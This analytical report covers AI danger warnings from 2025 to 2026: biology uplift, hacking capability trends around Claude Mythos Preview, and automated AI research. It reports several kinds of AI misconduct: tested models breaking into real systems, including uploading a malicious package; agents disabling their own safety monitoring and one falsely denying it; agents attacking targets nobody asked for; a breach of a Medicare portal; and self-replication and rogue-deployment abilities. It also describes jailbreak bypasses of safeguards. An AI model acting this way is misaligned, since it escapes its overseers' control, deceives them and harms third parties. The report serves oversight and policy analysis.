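The starting figure of 0.3% is odd because the earlier group of experts gave the same estimate for the risk before AI reached the level that was supposed to raise it to 1.5%. By the time of the second survey, o3 had been at that level for months. The comparison is rough, since the second group contained different people and used a slightly broader definition of an outbreak. Still, the matching figures may be a sign that people find a precursor alarming in advance and discount it once it arrives.

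### The position in late 2026

The strongest objection to the warnings is still that no controlled laboratory trial has shown AI giving novices a large advantage. But the big trial tested models from mid-2025, and its results were published almost eight months after its first session. Hong and colleagues caution against using it to estimate the worst that the best models could do, and they expect both the models and people's skill in using them to improve. The forecasters expected a repeat in 2026 to find that 7% of people with AI succeed, rising to 11% by 2030, but their record on such dates gives reason to doubt this timing.

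Novices may also be the wrong group to test. The seven experts OpenAI invited to try ChatGPT Agent thought it would most help graduate students and researchers who already had laboratory experience, though it still made mistakes that could set a semi-experienced person back months. Marcus had argued in 2024 that a single malicious expert would be enough. Experienced people can notice an AI model's errors and need less help, so trials on beginners could keep producing reassuring results for some time after the danger had grown.

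The companies have kept their safeguards in place. In 2026, OpenAI treated both GPT-5.5 and a specialised biology model, GPT-Rosalind-5.5, as High. GPT-Rosalind-5.5 scored 63% on a test about real laboratory procedures, compared with 56% for GPT-5.5. Anthropic still could not settle the question when it revised its policy in February 2026.

These safeguards work only on models that a company runs itself. OpenAI warned in June 2025 that other developers might not take the same precautions and that abilities like these could soon become widely available. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so the experts' most hopeful forecast, in which the risk fell back to 0.4%, assumed that developers would not release open-weight frontier models. The 2025 declarations were probably most useful to governments as advance notice that an open-weight model would one day be equally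 capable. By then, screening of DNA orders would have to provide much of the protection that company safeguards provide now.

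## Warnings about AI and hacking, 2025–2026

Testers can measure hacking more directly than help with biological weapons, because they can build a network of computers and ask a model to break into it. By early 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had about three years of such results. The results showed models improving quickly, but the most important model of that spring was still well ahead of the trend.

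### The trend before April 2026

In 2024 the best models could barely complete AISI's tasks for beginners, and no model completed an expert task before April 2025. AISI summarises progress as a *time horizon*, the length of the tasks a model can complete alone, measured by the time a human expert would need. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute's estimate of how long this horizon takes to double fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. The horizon would become 2.8 times as long in a year at the first rate and 5.9 times as long at the second.

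The February estimate is for tasks that models complete 80% of the time using at most 2.5 million *tokens* (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes), according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI kept that estimate internal at first, so the public had only the slower estimate in the two months before the next big advance.

The company Lyptus Research found similar growth using 291 tasks. The Decoder reports that the time horizon grew from 30 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about three hours for the best models of early 2026. It doubled every 9.8 months over the whole period, but every 5.7 months from 2024 on.

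Lyptus also found that OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could handle 10.5-hour tasks when allowed ten million tokens, compared with 3.1-hour tasks when allowed two million. The difference is 1.76 doublings, or about ten months of progress at the recent rate. An attacker with a larger budget than the testers could therefore already have had abilities that the tests suggested were almost a year away. The researchers concluded that they were probably still underestimating progress.

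Warning signs also appeared outside the laboratory. The blogger foxphilip points out in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the International AI Safety Report treated AI hacking as largely hypothetical in 2025, while the 2026 edition described real incidents, including partly automated attacks by states. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy think tank IAPS, singles out Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, as a notable jump.

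### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

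The news had already leaked through a badly configured website. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* describes the exposed draft post, in which Anthropic warned of "an upcoming wave of models" that would exploit flaws much faster than defenders could respond.

Project Glasswing was Anthropic's attempt to give defenders a head start. Anthropic let eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. It offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that maintain open-source software.

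AISI's results supported the claim that the model was unusually capable. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at 73% of expert tasks. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

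Counting only finished attacks would have given no warning before the jump from zero to 30%. Measured by steps completed, the February model got halfway through the attack, which supports giving partial credit in direct tests.

AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. But the institute's simulated company had no staff watching for intruders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether it would succeed against strong defences.

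### Exploiting flaws and finding them

An attacker has to find a flaw and then write an *exploit*, a way of using the flaw to make a computer do something it should not. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and reached different conclusions about these two abilities.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests on exploits into one index and compared the scores with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Sceptics had pointed out that the two models scored about the same on several tests. Epoch AI found that some testers had used an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and that other tests were too easy to show a difference between the models.

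Gemini 3 Pro scored zero in November 2025 on one of the harder tests, a set of complete simulated attacks. Mythos Preview, announced five months later, scored 29%. Google may well have been right to be reassured about its own model, but the zero was a very poor guide to how soon any company's model would be able to complete some of these attacks.

Epoch AI could not tell how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws. Among 21 large organisations, the number of publicly recorded serious flaws was 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May, but these organisations were also spending far more on looking for flaws. Mozilla found 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser with Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6, but that increase may also partly reflect a harder search.

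The best evidence on the other side comes from curl, a widely used and heavily checked program whose maintainers had already tried several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. The security company AISLE also claims that small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, but this is weaker evidence because a flaw is easier to recognise once someone has shown that it exists. Schneier goes further in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, saying it is untrue that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. Epoch AI's review does not support such a definite claim. It suggests that Mythos's main advantages in finding flaws were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered, both of which save human time.

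Forecasters who said that models would soon find large numbers of flaws were not predicting this advance, because older models could already do that. For exploits, extending Epoch AI's trend line would have put a model like Mythos Preview in about November 2026, or between July 2026 and May 2027 if the interval is right. AISI says the model also substantially exceeded AISI's own 8-month and 4.7-month trends. Lyptus was right that its figures were too low, but it did not say by how much. The people who had measured hacking most carefully were therefore right about the direction but expected the advance too late, which is more dangerous than expecting it too early.

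Anthropic forecast in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. That period has only just begun, but by September OpenAI had confirmed that its Astra model was at OpenAI's Critical level for hacking.

### What defenders did with the time

Defenders began quickly. The 22 May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic had also used the model to scan over 1,000 open-source projects, with these results for serious flaws:

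| Stage reached by 22 May | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview rated the flaw as serious | 6,202 |
| Experts had checked it | 1,752 |
| Experts confirmed that it was real | 1,587 |
| Experts confirmed that it was real and serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had reported it to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| The maintainers had fixed it | 75 |

Anthropic reported some of the 530 flaws without fully checking them, because the maintainers preferred that. Across all severities, 1,596 flaws were reported and 97 (6%) were fixed, according to figures relayed on the security mailing list Openwall (2026).

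Schneier found the small number of fixes suspicious and objected that Anthropic would not release details. The company had a reasonable explanation for the secrecy, since publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. It also had an explanation for the delay, because volunteers maintain much open-source software and many poor AI-written reports had already overloaded them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. If 75 fixes took the 45 days since the announcement, the other 455 would take about nine months at the same pace, although Anthropic expected the pace to rise.

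Organisations that owned their code fixed flaws much faster. Mozilla fixed all 271 of its flaws, and Anthropic's business customers fixed more than 2,100 in three weeks using a weaker public model. Response time now depended mostly on whether somebody had the staff and authority to change the code, because finding flaws was no longer the slow step.

On 2 June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations, in industries such as power, water and healthcare. It said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer yet had the safeguards needed for a general release. Seven days later it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone, 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out how quickly the company had moved from judging existing safeguards insufficient to selling a public version.

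Anthropic said at the launch that the safeguards had become robust enough. Its screening programs pass suspicious requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a *universal jailbreak*, a trick that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of harmful requests, and found none. However, AISI made progress towards one in a short trial. Anthropic gave the same model without the hacking safeguards, called Mythos 5, only to Glasswing partners. It had doubled the staff working on the safeguards in the month before the launch, so they took more than a week to build, but its statement of 2 June is still hard to reconcile with the release.

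If the safeguards hold, the more important deadline is when an equally capable open-weight model arrives. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put recent open models 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a gap of 6 to 7 months in October.

Whether that is long enough depends on how software companies handle flaws. By convention, a finder keeps a flaw secret for up to 90 days while the maintainers fix it, and for about 45 days after a fix so that users can install it. In the slowest case, that makes 135 days. Counting back from the date when an open-weight model would match Mythos Preview gives the last day on which a finder could report a flaw and still leave the full time:

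| Open-weight models trail by | They match Mythos Preview on | Last day to report a flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 7 August 2026 | 25 March 2026 |
| 6 months | 7 October 2026 | 25 May 2026 |
| 7 months | 7 November 2026 | 25 June 2026 |

With a four-month gap, the last day had passed before Anthropic announced the model. With a six-month gap, it came three days after the May update, when Anthropic still had 827 confirmed serious flaws to report. The actual situation was probably better, because maintainers took about two weeks on average to fix a serious flaw, and open-weight developers may need longer than usual to match a model so far ahead of the trend.

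The 45 days for users now look less safe. On 29 October, Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 had turned published Firefox fixes into working exploits before users received the update, for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. The race GAO described between intruders and system managers now starts when a developer publishes a fix, and intruders may have a working exploit before system managers have an update to install.

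Governments also used the time, mostly to warn and plan. British ministers wrote to business leaders about the danger, and Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes a security adviser who called the message "an alarm bell".

### Thirty days of early access

President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June, eight weeks after the announcement of Mythos Preview. The text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 30 days to set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. It gave them 60 days to do two further things:

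- create a classified test of hacking ability, with a threshold above which the director of the National Security Agency can designate a model as a "covered frontier model";
- design a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".

The 30 days therefore come before the first outside companies get the model, which may be well before the public does. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, says that a rejected May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry wanted 14. Thirty days is enough to test a model and perhaps to fix the worst flaws it finds in government systems, but it is much shorter than the 135 days that other software might need.

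The order says that it does not authorise compulsory licensing. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the scheme voluntary "in name only" and says the administration reportedly finished it in early August but did not publish it. Classifying the threshold keeps attackers from learning what the government can detect, but it also prevents outsiders from checking later whether the warning came at the right level.

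### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government intervened before the scheme existed. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, three days after the release of Fable 5, Anthropic received an export-control order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern.

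The cause was a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the method more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests than before.

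On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day, after 19 days. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the outcome a fragile truce.

If Anthropic's comparison is right, the order was a false alarm, because the bypass gave attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but it named the models it compared, so others could repeat the test. Officials had to judge the report quickly and could easily reverse the withdrawal. But defenders also lost Mythos 5 for two weeks of their intended head start, though Anthropic's other models remained available.

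The government and the company had no agreed way to tell a minor bypass from a dangerous one. Anthropic, with its partners, has since proposed a scale that would score a jailbreak on four points: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. This is close to what Grace meant by building a fire alarm, since people would agree in advance on what counts as a warning sign.

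OpenAI faced the same pressure two weeks later. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on 26 June the company confirmed it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted, but said such a process should not become the long-term default. The government had now delayed or interrupted the release of the leading models from two companies within a month of an order that disclaimed licensing.

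### Tests that reached real systems

That summer, several developers found that their hacking tests had caused some of the harm the tests were meant to predict. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. In one case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

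Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) partly blames the models, which discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. The testers' mistake also seems serious, because a model that believes it is in an exercise has effectively been told that its attacks can't do any harm.

Other developers had similar accidents. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests. The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) puts the number for Google at three. An OpenAI model under test reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. Since several developers made the same kind of error, one careless team is unlikely to be the explanation.

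Better tests could make such accidents worse. AISI wrote in April that its simulated networks were becoming too easy, and that it would need networks defended by active monitoring and people responding to intruders. A more realistic test gives better evidence of what a model could do to a real company, but it also gives the model fewer ways to tell the test from a real company. The remedy is containment, as it was at Asilomar. For hacking tests, that means a network with no route to the outside, which protects people even if the model is wrong about whether it is in a test.

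After its own incident in August, AISI paused its highest-risk tests for one to two months, depending on when in August the pause began. If the February trend still held, the length of the hacking tasks that the best models could complete grew by 16% to 34% during the pause.

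## Warnings about automated AI research and loss of control, 2025–2026

The faster AI improves, the more a pause in testing like AISI's shortens the notice that tests can give, and AI companies now use their models to help build the next ones. In the extreme case, called *recursive self-improvement*, an AI system would design and develop its own successor without people. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that this had not happened and was not inevitable, but that it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

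Automated AI research shortens the lead time for every other danger, although it does no direct harm itself, unlike hacking or help with weapons. If AI progress doubles in speed, an ability that was a year away is now six months away.

### Less notice of everything else

Suppose an ability doubles every *d* months and a developer tests for it every three months. Between tests, the ability grows by a factor of 2^(3/*d*), which is 1.4 if *d* is six and 2 if *d* is three. If the alert threshold is half the dangerous level, the lead time is one doubling. In the worst case, the ability passes the alert threshold just after a test and the developer loses three months:

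| Ability doubles every | Growth between tests | Lead time | Left in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.35 times | 7 months | 4 months |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 6 months | 3 months |
| 4 months | 1.7 times | 4 months | 1 month |
| 3 months | 2 times | 3 months | none |

The first and third rows match real estimates. Anthropic wrote that the length of the tasks AI models can reliably complete alone used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months for recent models. It discusses figures from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

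Anthropic's own examples don't show growth still speeding up. Its models could handle four-minute tasks in March 2024, tasks of about an hour and a half a year later, and 12-hour tasks a year after that. Task length therefore doubled every 2.7 months in the first year and every four months in the second. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but they show how much the estimated doubling time depends on the starting point.

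In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say that the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains is how much AI speeds up AI research. They warn that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative abilities arrive in the late 2020s. They suggest that planners reassess their assumptions if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research.

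### How much of the research AI leads

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. A Reuters story published by KSL, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, gives the starting point as 1% in March. Anthropic had its own models rate the work on a scale developed by Epoch AI. Claude collaborated with people on more than 90% of the research but did none of it fully autonomously.

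The company is thus using its own product to assess that product's contribution. A bigger problem is that the share of work AI leads does not show how much faster research is going. If Claude did its 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go 1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed this way, AI would have to do half the work instantly. The true gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because Claude's own work takes time.

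Anthropic's other measures have different weaknesses:

| Measure | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026 | Counts quantity, not quality |
| Poll of 130 research staff, March 2026 | Median estimate of 4 times as much output with AI | People are poor judges of their own productivity |
| Making a small training program run faster | 3 times faster in May 2025, 52 times in April 2026 | People set the goal and the measure |
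| Choosing the next step in a research session | Claude's choice beat the researcher's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026 | Covers only 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour |

The last measure is the most interesting because Anthropic thinks people's remaining advantage lies in judging which problems and results matter. But the company picked moments when the researcher's choice could be improved, so the 64% doesn't show that Claude has better judgement overall. The rise from 51% is better evidence because each model faced the same moments.

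Outsiders have been sceptical of the staff estimates. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found its conclusion inadequately supported. METR thought that a staff survey in the report provided little evidence about the risk, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the chance that AI might greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

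In July, Thomas Kwa argued in METR's *Notes* that eight times as much code plausibly meant that coding agents had more than doubled individual researchers' productivity. In August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic reported that its research was significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. Both claims can be true because researchers who work twice as fast may still have to wait for computers to run their experiments. By November, Anthropic had declared that its threshold for automated research had been met, based on an expected doubling.

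The best outside check so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had extensive access and could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster, which is a sensible reason, but readers have to trust METR's judgement on evidence that METR itself thought could be interpreted in several ways.

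### Pretraining loss

Companies train a language model in two main stages. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for doing tasks well. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gives the correct token probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, and testers average this over the whole text. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 60% gives 0.51.

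In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's record and proposed that developers use loss, which can also be expressed as perplexity, as a common measure. Companies would agree on limits that serve as alert thresholds, and would cross each one only after reaching a milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If the loss was calculated with natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year before the change and 14% a year after it.

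One advantage of loss as a warning sign is that it has remained usable while models have mastered many other tests. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

Loss does not capture anything that happens in the second stage. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology during those years, so an alarm based on loss alone would probably have missed it.

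The number is also hard to compare between companies because they use different training data and split text into tokens differently. Mowshowitz reports a concern that OpenAI's graph may not correct for a change in how the company splits text. Toby Ord, who wrote the study of the atomic bomb, suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that its test sample is small.

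Yudkowsky objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. This seems to be the main obstacle to using loss as a threshold. Unlike Fermi with his neutron readings, AI developers have no theory for predicting the loss at which a model can run AI research on its own.

It is also unclear what caused the faster fall. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. If so, the fall is partly a catch-up and should slow down, whereas a fall caused by AI-led research could continue or steepen. The blogger nostalgebraist makes a similar argument about Anthropic in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. On a general index of ability, the rate of progress roughly doubled once at OpenAI, in 2024, and once at Anthropic, in late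 2025. OpenAI's speedup came with models trained to reason at length, before AI agents were much use to researchers, so Anthropic's may be the same step taken later.

The wider evidence is mixed. Epoch AI found that progress on three of four capability measures sped up around the time reasoning models arrived, while the fourth showed no change. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader indexes show no break in trend to match the one in OpenAI's loss. METR hypothesizes that this gap may exist because models differ in how well they use longer outputs. There is good evidence that OpenAI's pretraining improved quickly in 2026, but only weak evidence that AI was the reason.

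### Computing power as a legal trigger

California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. European law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵. Lawmakers chose computing power as the measure because larger training runs had reliably produced more capable models.

In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that Anthropic had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and that public estimates had usually been too high. Most of that year's Claude models therefore fall outside California's definition of a frontier model. One larger model brings a developer under the law, but the reports required for each new frontier model do not cover the smaller ones.

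Any fixed limit on training compute becomes less useful as training methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell by three quarters each year, matching a model trained with 10²⁶ operations would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations after one year and about 6 × 10²⁴ after two, which is also below the European limit.

There are still good reasons to keep the trigger. A developer has to reserve the computers before training starts, so it can tell officials about a large model earlier than any test of the model could. A model also can't disguise how much computing power went into it, whereas METR researchers reported in November that recent models were increasingly able to tell tests of their alignment from tests of their ability.

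Large computers may also remain necessary for the biggest advances. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements in method help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. In his hypothetical example, one method makes a run of 10²⁰ operations 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ operations four times as efficient. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Sarma and colleagues count trends in computing power among the few forecasting inputs with predictive value.

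The computing power used to train a model can help regulators decide which models to examine, but a model shouldn't be ignored just because it used less. A low limit places little burden on developers if crossing it only requires them to notify officials and run tests. Lawmakers could add other triggers, such as test results or a company's total computing power, to catch capable models that fall below the limit.

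### Tests of self-replication

An AI agent that could copy itself to other computers and keep running there would be hard to shut down. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, December 2024) reported that two open-weight models made working copies of themselves in 50% and 90% of trials. The title overstates the result, because the models copied themselves on a computer they already controlled, which is much easier than surviving on the internet.

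AISI's *RepliBench* (Black and colleagues, 2025) divided self-replication into 20 kinds of task. For 15 of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. For nine, it did so even on the hardest versions. If attempts are independent, a 50% chance over ten attempts requires only about a 7% chance on each. Black and colleagues concluded that the models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving quickly.

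Both sets of results predate the large advances of 2026. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. The word "minimal" matters because starting such a group is much easier than keeping it going once people look for it. A frontier model also needs specialised, closely watched computers, whereas a worm like Morris's could run on ordinary ones. Still, METR's finding is less reassuring than the earlier tests because it concerns agents already at work.

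### Incidents and late reports

If models recognise when they are being tested, their behaviour in ordinary use becomes more important evidence. On 16 September 2026 OpenAI said it would regularly publish reports of unexpected or unauthorised AI behaviour, and disclosed six incidents. By 16 October it had disclosed 19, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (Fortune, October 2026). Most dated from May or June, so OpenAI disclosed them at least eleven weeks after they happened. The rise from six to 19 reflects increased disclosure and is not evidence that OpenAI's agents were behaving worse.

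On 20 October, OpenAI described two further cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. The company said the behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation (*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, ABC News, October 2026). Unlike NASA after the Apollo 1 fire, OpenAI could not trace the cause.

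In the most serious delay, the Australian government did not learn until September that an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, its public health insurance scheme, in June. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

The delay was between nine weeks and four months, depending on the exact dates. If the length of tasks agents can complete doubles every four months, that length would have grown by 40% to 100% during the delay. By the time the government learned about these agents, better ones had probably already replaced them. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but a loss of control counts as one only if it causes death or injury, so a similar breach in California might not have qualified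 on that basis.

Calculating a rate from the nineteen cases would also require the number of actions OpenAI's agents took. Anthropic published something closer to a rate. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time, and its screening blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000 actions that month. Some were presumably harmless, since screening also produces false alarms.

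Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) of Apollo Research warn that without a clear definition of loss of control, people may raise false alarms over minor events and fail to recognise real warnings. They distinguish three degrees:

- *Deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain.
- *Bounded loss of control* causes great damage and is difficult but possible to contain.
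- *Strict loss of control* is permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

The Medicare breach looks like a deviation, which is one degree of loss of control. Calling it a loss of control without specifying the degree would invite the objection that nobody was hurt.

### Whether to slow down

Preparing safeguards in advance shortens the response time, and slowing development lengthens the lead time. If a danger is four months away and the response takes six, the response comes two months too late. Halving the speed of progress would double the lead time to eight months, leaving two months to spare.

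On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His first reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that the OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face had acted together against targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over a large share of the internet's computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

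Amodei thinks calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He argues that an extra year or two would now let researchers study models that do deceive and cheat. He proposed three steps: placing outside evaluators inside each company, setting common limits among companies in democratic countries, and seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk responded favourably.

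Earlier in 2026, according to The Decoder, Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from being able to delay or temporarily suspend frontier AI development. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that stopping or pausing was infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and the benefits would be lost. He asked instead for laws that include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

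Kaplan supports shared measures but doubts that loss alone is enough to define a limit. Lorica summarises two of the problems. Such a limit would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment difficulties, and they could use the waiting time to invent better training methods. The second problem applies to many kinds of speed limit, because a company barred from training a larger model can still do research that improves the next one.

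Some departing staff think the companies are not acting responsibly. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026), quoting the New York Times, notes that Amodei's essay came days after an employee quit over safety. Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic that month, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was behaving responsibly (Center for AI Safety, September 2026, *AISN #81*). David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary (*OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...*, Digital Market Reports, October 2026). Both men criticized how the companies behave more than how they measure risk, so better measurements would not resolve their concerns.

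Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that the race is dangerous but objects to the industry setting its own pace. He believes Amodei is sincere, but notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and that every part of the plan would benefit the company. Amodei had compared the evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. He expects evaluators without government backing to earn far less than the staff they work beside and eventually to apply for jobs at the company.

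The record partly supports Karpf. Anthropic could remove most of the key evidence from METR's October assessment, which a government inspector might not have allowed. But METR had publicly rejected the reasoning in Anthropic's February report, so it was not simply repeating what the company wanted. Karpf's objection is stronger against relying on voluntary evaluators permanently than against using them until a law exists, since the alternative for now is less outside scrutiny.

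The disagreement is therefore only partly about the evidence. Someone who accepts gw's explanation of the loss curve has less reason to fear an immediate runaway but could still want slower development because of the incidents, and someone who accepts Amodei's could still refuse to let Anthropic design the limits. Amodei's forecast of 6 to 12 months can at least be checked, because it covers March to September 2027.
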